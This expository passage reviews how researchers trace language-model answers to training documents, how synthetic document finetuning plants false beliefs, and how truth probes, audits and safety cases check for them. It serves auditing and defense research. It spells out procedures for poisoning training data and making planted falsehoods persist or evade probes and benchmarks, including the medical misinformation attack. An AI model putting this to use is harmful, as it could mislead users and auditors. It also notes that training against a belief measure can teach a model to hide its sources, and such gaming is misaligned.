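Here $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The training gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss on the document would change if each weight increased slightly. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives describing how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of $H$ estimates how the weights would shift without the document. The query gradient $\nabla L(q)$ then converts this shift into a change in the loss on the answer. A positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less probable.

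Suppose a model has only two weights, the query gradient is $(2, 1)$, and $H$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second.

| Document | Training gradient | Product of the two gradients | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 8 + 1 = 9 | 8/4 + 1 = 3 |
| B | (1, 3) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2/4 + 3 = 3.5 |

Document A looks more important only if the Hessian is left out of the calculation. A's gradient is mainly on the first weight, where the curvature is sharp. If A were removed, the other training documents would keep that weight close to its current value.

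A real Hessian is far too large to compute. For a model with 125 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, it would have about 16 quadrillion entries and take up more than 60 petabytes. Researchers therefore approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compare three approaches:

- **GradSim** leaves the Hessian out and measures only the similarity of the two gradients.
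- **TrackStar** estimates the curvature from how the gradients of many examples vary together, after compressing each gradient with a random projection. It also gives less weight to patterns that most of the queries share, such as the wording of a question template.
- **K-FAC** treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix of 768 by 3,072, this replaces 5.6 trillion entries with about 10 million.

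Even an exact calculation might not predict the effect of removing a document, because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite evidence that leave-one-out effects vary with the randomness of training and can miss the combined effect of a group of documents, such as the fifty pages about Cavalli. Removing redundant components one at a time can likewise miss their combined effect.

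### Comparing influence on two rival answers

An auditor can cancel much of the effect of the wording that Cavalli's two biographies share by subtracting a document's influence on one answer from its influence on the other:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, q_{\text{Uk}}) - I(z, q_{\text{Oh}})$$

The scores below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Document | Influence on "Uk" | Influence on "Oh" | Difference |
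|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalli's Ukopnwm biography | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Cavalli's Ohfgrgr biography | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Biography of someone with the same employer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Biography of another Ukopnwm graduate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The biography that contradicts the answer comes second when documents are ranked by their influence on "Uk" alone. Ranking by the difference moves it to the bottom and gives a score of zero to the biography that has influence only because of its general wording. But the biography of the other Ukopnwm graduate now comes a close second, because it also makes "Uk" more probable. The difference favors documents that support one university over the other, whether or not they are about Cavalli.

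This method works well for contradictions because the auditor already knows both answers. It is harder to use on an ordinary error, where the auditor must choose a suitable alternative from many.

### Keyword search against gradients

A much simpler method is to search the training data for the words in the prompt and answer, without using the model. BM25, a standard search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words.

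In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested whether tracing methods that use the model could beat one that doesn't. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they express. They then selected facts the model had learned during fine-tuning, which were those whose right answer ranked first afterwards but had not been in the model's top three before.

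One alternative to BM25 was TracIn, which compares the gradients of a query and a training example at several points in training. Another method compared the model's internal vectors for the two. The researchers also built a dataset of invented facts about numbered entities, varying the wording and switching between Arabic and Roman numerals so that word matching would help less.

Each method's score was the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct sentence, averaged over queries and multiplied by 100. A method that always ranked a correct sentence first would score 100, and one whose first correct sentence always came second would score 50.

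| Method, applied to the fine-tuned model | Real facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 64.3 | 99.6 |

On real facts, BM25 outperformed the two model-based methods, even though the setup favored them. To save computation, they ranked only a few hundred candidates per query, including all the correct sentences, while BM25 searched the whole collection. The best combination of the two reached only 67.7.

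Akyürek and colleagues suggest that saturation explains part of this result. A model that already gives the right answer with near certainty can learn almost nothing from another example, so the gradient is close to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit for "Uk" is −0.5 when the probability of "Uk" is 0.5, but only −0.01 when the probability is 0.99. They tried to select facts that were new to mT5, but the model had seen all of Wikipedia in its original training and may have partly learned many of them. The invented facts were certainly new, which may be one reason the gradients worked so well on them.

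The invented dataset also reduced BM25's advantage by design. Keyword search would be hard to beat for Cavalli, since his name occurs in only a few documents. But BM25 searches for the words of the answer as well as the question, so it would rank the Ukopnwm biography higher when given "Ukopnwm" and the other biography higher when given "Ohfgrgr", regardless of which university the model outputs. Its ranking therefore can't show that the model learned anything from either document.

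### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and applied it to a full training set. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and traced its answers to 5,415 factual questions. TrackStar reduces the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers, but the index still took up 87 terabytes.

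They measured whether the retrieved passages stated the fact and, separately, whether those passages influenced the answer. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage, recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, and averaged this change over the top ten passages. The table also includes a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

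| Collection and method | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia, TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia, TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| C4, BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| C4, TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found had more than twice the effect on the answer. The sentences that the dataset lists as stating each fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, so a method that retrieved exactly those sentences would still have had less effect than TrackStar. But the facts were matched to sentences automatically, so some matches are wrong.

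This is good evidence that the two goals differ, but it doesn't show what would happen if the passages were missing from the original training data. A model may have learned a fact so thoroughly from a passage that another training step on it has little effect. The test also suits gradient methods, because they use the similarity of two gradients to estimate the effect of a training step, which is what the test measures. Chang and colleagues chose it because retraining a model of this size each time was impractical.

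A small test can greatly overstate a method's accuracy. TRAK, a gradient method from 2023, scored 0.401 on the reciprocal-rank measure, where 1 is perfect, when the researchers gave it about 300 distractors per fact, as earlier studies had done. With all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. They attribute much of the drop to TRAK's choice of gradient and to its failure to scale gradients to the same length, which lets texts with large gradients dominate.

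Many of the passages that TrackStar ranked highly seem to support a guess at the answer. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as a podcast listing returned for a question about Cadillac. As models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact, but it still trailed BM25 by a wide margin in the largest model.

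Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. TrackStar found a supporting passage for only 28.5% of them, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the dataset's answer was "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer. An auditor may therefore find no document that states a false answer, because the model has combined associations from many documents instead of learning the error from one.

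Results for larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues that used a version of K-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool for the open OLMo models, searches the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word, without using gradients. An auditor can easily check an exact match, but it doesn't show that the passage caused the output, and the tool can miss a document that states the same claim in other words. Exact matching would also be of little use if a model trained on SynWikiBio produced only the university name "Ukopnwm", because each of the 25 universities appears in about 120 of the 3,000 biographies on average.

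### Removing a fact's documents to test the ranking

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against models trained without the relevant text. For facts, the experiment had three steps:

1. **Train a full model.** They trained one GPT-2-type model with 356 million parameters on Wikipedia and another on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.
2. **Train a filtered model.** For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one entity if it occurred in fewer than 30,000 sentences. They then trained a new model on the remaining text.
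3. **Rank the training sentences.** For facts that only the full model knew, they checked whether influence functions ranked sentences naming both entities near the top.

The facts came from BEAR, a benchmark in which the model chooses among 5 to 60 possible answers. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under all three wordings. The analysis covered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

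| Outcome | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with enough support in the text | 601 | 3,221 |
| Right only in the full model | 52 | 261 |
| Right in both models | 61 | 398 |
| Right only in the filtered model | 30 | 158 |
| Wrong in both models | 458 | 2,404 |

Filtering lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. Models trained on the filtered text still answered correctly on more than half of the facts that the full models had learned, even without the sentences expected to teach those facts. The filters may have missed unusual names for an entity, and they left in many sentences about common entities such as France. The filtered models could also have guessed some answers from general patterns.

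The filtered Wikipedia model got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing text can weaken a competing answer. For example, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw can become more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their training data in different orders, and the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the 261 facts that disappeared may have done so for reasons unrelated to the sentences about them.

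For facts that only the full model knew, the researchers ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the right answer and on a wrong one. They searched 5 million ordinary sentences plus those they had removed for the fact. On average, all three methods scored the removed sentences higher, but they were much less reliable for individual facts. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities in the fact on Common Corpus, and at most 26% did on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, K-FAC did nearly as well, and GradSim did worst.

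The same methods often worked better for grammar. When the researchers traced the model's use of phrases such as "there are few", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the construction. K-FAC worked best for all four grammatical patterns they tested, so they consider it the most consistent method overall.

For facts, most of the highly ranked sentences named only one of the two entities. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten named only one and 19% named both. About 22% had no main verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think scaling every gradient to the same length gives too much weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

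These figures probably understate how often the methods found relevant text, because the researchers counted a sentence as correct only if it named both entities. A sentence that mentions only Poland can still make "Poland" a more likely answer, and the researchers had removed many such sentences from the filtered model's training data. The study shows that influence functions often fail to return a statement of the fact, but it doesn't rule out that the other sentences affected the answer, because the researchers never removed the top-ranked sentences and trained again.

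It also doesn't show how well the subtraction works on conflicting claims. Ranking sentences by their influence on the right answer alone gave similar results, probably because no particular sentences supported the wrong answers. In Cavalli's case, the training data contain a biography for each university, so the subtraction might help more.

BM25 scored below the best influence method when the researchers applied the same subtraction to it. The subtraction cancels most of the words in the two queries and leaves only the names of the rival answers, so a sentence about Poland scores almost as well as one about Warsaw and Poland. BM25 did much better without the subtraction. An auditor should therefore use ordinary keyword search to find documents that state a claim.

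### Retraining without the documents

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) directly measured what happens when a model trains without certain documents. The researchers used OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data and many intermediate versions. From a point early in training, they retrained the model on the next batch twice, once with some documents replaced and once with the original batch, and compared the two resulting models.

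For simple facts such as capitals, the researchers first replaced the documents that mentioned both entities, which made up 0.5 to 4.7% of a batch. Accuracy fell on facts the model would normally have learned from the batch, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either entity, accuracy on these facts did not exceed the baseline. This affected 17 to 44% of the documents, yet accuracy on other facts hardly changed. The model learned the facts sooner when the researchers moved documents that mentioned both entities to an earlier batch.

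Documents that name both entities therefore help a model learn a fact but don't fully explain how it learns it. The model might have retained something from earlier batches, or combined several documents that each gave part of the answer. This fits the Wikipedia results of Sindlinger and colleagues, where many facts survived filtering.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested multiple-choice exam questions, which often have no obvious pair of names to search for. They used BM25 to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question, then replaced those documents. For comparison, they did the same with a search based on text-embedding similarity. The table gives accuracy on questions the model would normally have learned by that point.

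| Model and benchmark | Original documents | Without BM25's results | Without the embedding search's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

So keyword search can find documents that affect the model, at least in large groups. Chang and colleagues found that BM25's passages have less effect than TrackStar's, but the two results are compatible because Chang and colleagues measured the effect of one extra training step on each passage. Nadkarni and colleagues did not test gradient methods, so it is unclear whether removing TrackStar's top passages would have lowered accuracy further.

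Repeated training runs gave different results even with identical data and starting weights, which the researchers attribute to how training spreads the work across processors. They therefore repeated each experiment three or five times. An auditor who removed the Ukopnwm biography, retrained once and saw the answer change could not be sure the missing biography was the cause.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names throughout the training data with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A person kept the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the models could not accumulate facts about anyone. Without supporting text, the models' recall was close to chance, even though the software had missed an estimated 10 to 13% of names. When the answer was in a supplied text, they did better than ordinary models trained on the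 same documents.

This suggests that models use names to connect scattered statements into a stored claim. But Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names in the test questions, and no model could identify where an unspecified person studied, so the test itself caused some of the poor recall. The experiment also provides little evidence about which documents a model learns a particular fact from, because it altered nearly all of them.

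### Who can trace a model's answers

All of these methods need the training data, and some need much more.

| Method | Model weights | Training data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search or exact matching | Not needed | Needed | A searchable index |
| Influence functions | Needed | Needed | Gradients for every document searched |
| Retraining from an intermediate point | Needed | Needed in the original order | Saved checkpoints and the state of the training algorithm |

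Most developers don't release their training data, so an outside auditor can often patch a model's activations but not trace its answers to training documents. Nadkarni and colleagues could retrain OLMo 2 only because its developers had released everything listed in the last row of the table.

The amount of computation required also limits who can do this work. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of GPU time, including failed runs, on models with at most 356 million parameters. Searching with BM25 takes far less computation, so an auditor with access to the data could search with it first and then apply influence functions only to the documents it returns. This would miss influential documents that share few words with the question.

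For most commercial models, only the developer can trace an answer, as Anthropic did when it found a fault in the training data of Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can search public web archives for the claim. A match shows that the claim was available online, but not that the developer trained the model on that page.

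## Testing audits on planted false claims, 2025 to 2026

An auditor who concludes from a released model's activations that it treats a claim as true usually cannot check that conclusion, because outsiders have no record of what the model learned. Researchers can create such a record by planting a false claim in a model's training documents. They then know which claim the model learned and which documents it learned from, and they can compare the model with a copy that was not trained on those documents.

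The Cavalli biographies meet most of these conditions, but Cavalli is invented, so neither of his universities is factually wrong. In 2025 and 2026, researchers instead planted falsehoods about the real world to test whether anything inside a model distinguishes a learned falsehood from learned truths.

### Writing a world around the claim

Most of these experiments use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the procedure, which has six steps:

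1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. Summarize it as a list of key facts.
3. Have a language model suggest types of document that might mention each fact, such as news articles or textbook chapters.
4. Develop each type into specific ideas, and generate several documents for each idea.
5. Have a language model criticize and revise the documents to make them more realistic and consistent.
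6. Fine-tune the target model on the documents as if they were additional pretraining text.

To plant the claim that Cavalli attended Ohfgrgr, a researcher might generate alumni newsletters, conference programs and local news profiles, all written as if it were true. Wang and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents per claim, whereas SynWikiBio has one biography for each of Cavalli's universities.

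The researchers first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the planted claims. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

Wang and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. In their most demanding test, they give the model full descriptions of the true and false versions of a claim and ask which is more likely. Models chose the planted claim less often when it was less plausible. After training on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem, but it recognized the inverse-square law as correct when shown both.

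### What a truth probe separates

Because answers vary so much with the question, researchers also look for signs of belief in the activations. A linear truth probe tries to tell from an activation whether the model represents a statement as true. To train one, researchers run the model on statements that people have labeled true or false and save an activation $h$ for each. The simplest version subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, and classifies a new statement by which side of the midpoint it falls on:

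$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{"true" if } w^{\top}h > w^{\top}\,\frac{\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}}}{2}$$

Marks and Tegmark studied this probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on SDF, they found that it generalized at least as well as logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier. They also found that shifting activations along the probe's direction changed the model's judgments of truth, so the direction did more than correlate with the labels.

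Wang and colleagues trained such a probe on 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe then classified simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers with an average accuracy of 0.95, so what it detects is not specific to translation.

The probe works on ordinary statements but may not work on planted ones. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and ordinary truths and falsehoods differ only in the first. Planted falsehoods have the same first coordinate as truths but a different second one.

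| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Planted falsehood | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |

With a threshold of zero, a probe trained on ordinary statements uses the direction (1, 0) and classifies the planted falsehood as true. A probe trained on both ordinary statements and planted falsehoods could find the direction (1, −1) and classify the planted claim as false. The second coordinate might represent doubt, but it might only reflect something unusual about the documents used to plant the claim.

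### Four levels of plausibility

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of probe experiment in *Believe It or Not*, a broader study of planted claims. They planted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one at a time, and sorted them into four classes.

| Class | Example of a planted claim | What the model already had |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No training data that contradict it |
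| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic knowledge that plainly contradicts it |

The researchers' full list of after-cutoff falsehoods includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened. This may be a mistake, since they describe their false versions as ones in which notable events did not occur. Either way, even planted claims need to be checked against an outside source.

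The classes are only a rough guide to difficulty. The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions was a better predictor, explaining about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility predicted success less well than this probability did.

### What makes a planted claim stick

Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to favor a planted claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents (roughly 1 to 5 million tokens), though egregious claims needed more. When the researchers made the documents more varied but kept the total at 40,000, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it applied the claim much more widely. An auditor who asks only direct questions could therefore miss the difference between a claim the model only repeats and one it uses in other reasoning.

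The apparent authority of the documents made little difference. Replacing fictional people and institutions with well-known ones did not strengthen the claims, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened them on some tests. Li, Cao and colleagues had found that when two biographies conflict, models favor the one written like a newspaper article over the one written like a novel. The results are compatible because in SDF every document supports the same claim, so no sources conflict.

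The researchers added a warning to every document stating that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another version, they also identified which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, even though the model could recognize the documents as false when asked. So a developer can't assume that a correction makes a false page in the training data harmless.

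### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely a planted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They measure it by generality, robustness and internal representation. They compare SDF with prompting, using the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts, and with AlphaEdit, which changes the weights directly.

Generality is whether the model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. To test this for the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. AlphaEdit did poorly on such tests. SDF and prompting generally passed them, though their results were weaker for egregious claims in practical tasks.

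To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text supporting the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) usually kept it unless the claim was egregious. For example, one model was trained to believe that Kansas voters had approved an August 2022 amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, which they had actually rejected. After the warning, it still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while a prompted model gave the correct result.

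In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken planted claims, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that training may not have taught models to re-examine claims they have already learned.

Detailed evidence changed SDF models' answers more than requests for scrutiny did. The answers changed substantially when the models received a full account of the true version, especially when they appeared to find it on the web while acting as agents. But this creates a conflict between context and memory, and a model that follows the new document may still store the false claim in its weights. The test shows that the model can be corrected in context, but it does not show that the model already knew the claim was false.

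These results depend on another model's judgment of the answers, and the researchers left out answers that model found ambiguous. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of Wang and colleagues' study, argues that measurement is the core problem in this research and that models have many belief-like tendencies rather than clear beliefs that one test could reveal.

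### Why direct edits failed

AlphaEdit is a successor to MEMIT. To limit the damage that an edit does to other subjects, it allows only changes $\Delta$ that leave the MLP layer's response to a large sample of other activations as it was:

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

Here $W$ is the matrix to edit and the columns of $K_0$ are activations from ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia passages.

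The method needs a subject, an old answer and a new answer, as in changing France's capital from Paris to Rome. The planted claims were much more complicated, so the researchers split each universe context into single-sentence facts and rewrote these in the required form. Short sentences such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" left the model unable to connect the facts. In longer sentences, the activation at the subject's last token also contains information about all the preceding words, so the edit attached the new answer to that whole context instead of to the subject.

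Generating more rewrites of each fact did not consistently help. The choice of layer is unlikely to be the main problem, since Hase and colleagues found that ROME could insert single facts at almost any layer of GPT-J. The result therefore shows that AlphaEdit is poor at planting a detailed narrative, but it is weak evidence about whether AlphaEdit could change one short fact, such as Cavalli's university.

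### Two ways to probe a planted falsehood

For the first probe experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression on layer 35 activations from Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false statements that categorized real people, companies, plants and other entities. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about the planted claims, each filled in once with the true answer and once with the false one. A question counted toward the planted claim only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

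By this measure, the probe mostly classified falsehoods planted through synthetic document finetuning (SDF) as true, except for egregious ones. An auditor who trusted the probe would have concluded that the model correctly represented these claims as true and their real counterparts as false.

The probe gave a similar reading for claims that the researchers had only placed in the prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned those claims when challenged. A high score on a standard truth probe therefore doesn't show that a claim is deeply held, or even that it is in the weights. The scores were also less reliable when the researchers used short conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. In conversations, the probe gave high scores to the false versions even in the unmodified model.

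The second experiment tested whether any linear probe could find the planted falsehoods. The researchers used SDF to plant 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on layer 15 to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They included the planted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing what the model had learned from synthetic documents.

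These adversarial probes detected most of the planted false claims. They missed every claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Linear probes could not distinguish these missed claims from real knowledge, though a nonlinear probe might.

In a variant, Slocum and colleagues left the planted truths out of the training data, so a probe could use any trace of synthetic documents. The probe then caught more of the before-cutoff claims, but still missed all the after-cutoff ones and some of the others. It probably caught the additional claims by detecting how the model had learned them.

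Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a false claim differently from a true one without disbelieving it. They broke one adversarial probe down into the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that some respond to false statements, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something is normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly learned to recognize the documents' style.

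An auditor of a released model would also find it hard to build such a probe. The researchers left the topic they were testing out of the training data, but they trained the probe on other falsehoods planted in the same way. False claims that a model learned from ordinary web pages may not share a common trace the way planted ones do, and an auditor who doesn't yet know which claims are false can't label training examples.

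### Side effects of planting

Planted claims can also be unusually easy to find. SDF models tend to mention the planted subject where it isn't relevant. One model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought the drug up when a user asked for advice on careers in healthcare policy. Asking models whether they had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted claim.

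Fine-tuning a model on a planted claim also leaves strong traces in its activations. Slocum and colleagues ran an original and a fine-tuned model on ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations. Tokens decoded from this difference often concerned the planted claim, even though the text was unrelated. An audit that relies on these traces might miss a falsehood that a model learned from a few scattered pages.

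To reduce the effect, the researchers mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also began each synthetic document with a fixed marker, which they did not train the model to predict. As a result, the model learned to bring up the claim mainly after the marker, and it largely lost the ability to identify what it had been trained on. It still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

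Planting one false claim can change a model's other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. A model with 8 billion parameters kept unrelated beliefs more stable but did not always update the related ones.

Sutradhar and Roger found that models with a planted false claim became worse at telling invented things from real ones more generally. They asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral named "orrenite", were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-8B gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were real, while models that each had one planted claim gave an average of 0.343. Confidence in real things barely changed. A test of an audit method should therefore include claims that nobody planted, to check that the method isn't just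 responding to the model's increased credulity.

### False claims supplied in a tag

SDF requires a new training run for every set of claims. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its prompt as true. Each training document followed a tag containing the claim it supported, and the researchers trained the model to predict only the document. They added documents about true claims so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood.

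They then tested claims that had not appeared in training. Their main measure was the belief rate, the share of responses in which the model acts on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source, in either its reasoning or its answer. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. But the same generator had written both the training and test claims. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 after 100 training claims and 0.6 after 4,000.

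The claim is in the prompt, so it is not a stored claim in the sense used so far. A model may also just be complying with the tag. Sutradhar and Roger tested for this by counting how many of the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false". The table gives the average count per layer, over layers 16 to 28, just after the model read the tag.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Words suggesting falsity |
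|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF | The falsehood planted in this model | 0.006 |
| SDF | Falsehoods planted in other models | 0.324 |
| Trained on tags | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on tags | True | 0.010 |

The SDF models are a useful control because the lens still read other false claims as false in them. In the tag-trained model, it showed almost no difference between true and false claims. The result was the same when the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, so it is unlikely that the original lens was misreading activations changed by fine-tuning.

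The falsity count poorly predicted how firmly the tag-trained model held individual claims. The model kept a false claim after two rebuttals in only 47% of conversations, and it was no more likely to drop claims with higher counts. Training had also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the absence of words such as "false" may partly reflect a general reduction in signs of doubt.

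Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to reward responses that acted on the claim without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose further and matched SDF's on some tests. But they warn that training directly against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust, since the model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more strongly. The same problem would arise if a developer trained a model to score well on the probe or lens that an auditor later used.

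Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained on tags without this extra stage, acted on about 90% of the false claims. But it was mostly following the tag, since it acted on the claims without citing the prompt in at most 20% of responses.

### When a falsehood looks like knowledge

A developer may also train on false claims without knowing it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds medical misinformation to The Pile, a large public training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made models more likely to produce harmful medical errors. The poisoned models still scored as well as unpoisoned ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models.

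A benchmark tests a limited set of questions, so it can miss the damage from a few false claims that affect none of them. Looking inside the model could in principle help, but Alber and colleagues did not test this. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a truth probe would be least useful for plausible falsehoods that little else in the training data contradicts. Those are also the claims a human reviewer is most likely to overlook.

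A truth probe or lens can at best show what the model represents as true. If a model has learned from thousands of consistent documents that a drug is safe, its activations may look the same whether or not the drug is safe. Auditors can use these tools to detect when a model's output conflicts with what the model represents as true, but a well-planted falsehood produces no such conflict.

Alber and colleagues proposed a defense that compares a model's medical statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In their test, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content without using the model's internal state. The method can be only as accurate and up to date as the database, but it gives the auditor a reference unaffected by the poisoned training data.

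## Using internal audits as evidence before release, 2025 to 2026

Most audits of a model's internals have no measured detection rate, unlike the knowledge-graph check that Alber and colleagues tested on medical misinformation. An audit that finds no faults is reassuring only if someone knows how often it would have found a real one. A developer who wants to cite such an audit as a reason to release a model also has to state what the audit was meant to show and why the result supports it.

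### Claims, arguments and evidence

Assurance is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write these arguments in documents called safety cases. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that a safety case usually consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is a set of trusted facts such as test results, and an argument is the rule that connects the two. They list seven families of evidence for AI systems, including expert judgment, data from real use, and mechanistic evidence, which comes from inside the model.

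Research on model internals often supplies evidence without the argument needed to draw a conclusion from it. Suppose a truth probe classifies all 300 of a model's dosage statements as true. To conclude that the doses are safe, a developer needs a rule such as "statements that this probe classifies as true agree with current drug labels". The experiments with planted claims showed that such a rule fails for plausible falsehoods.

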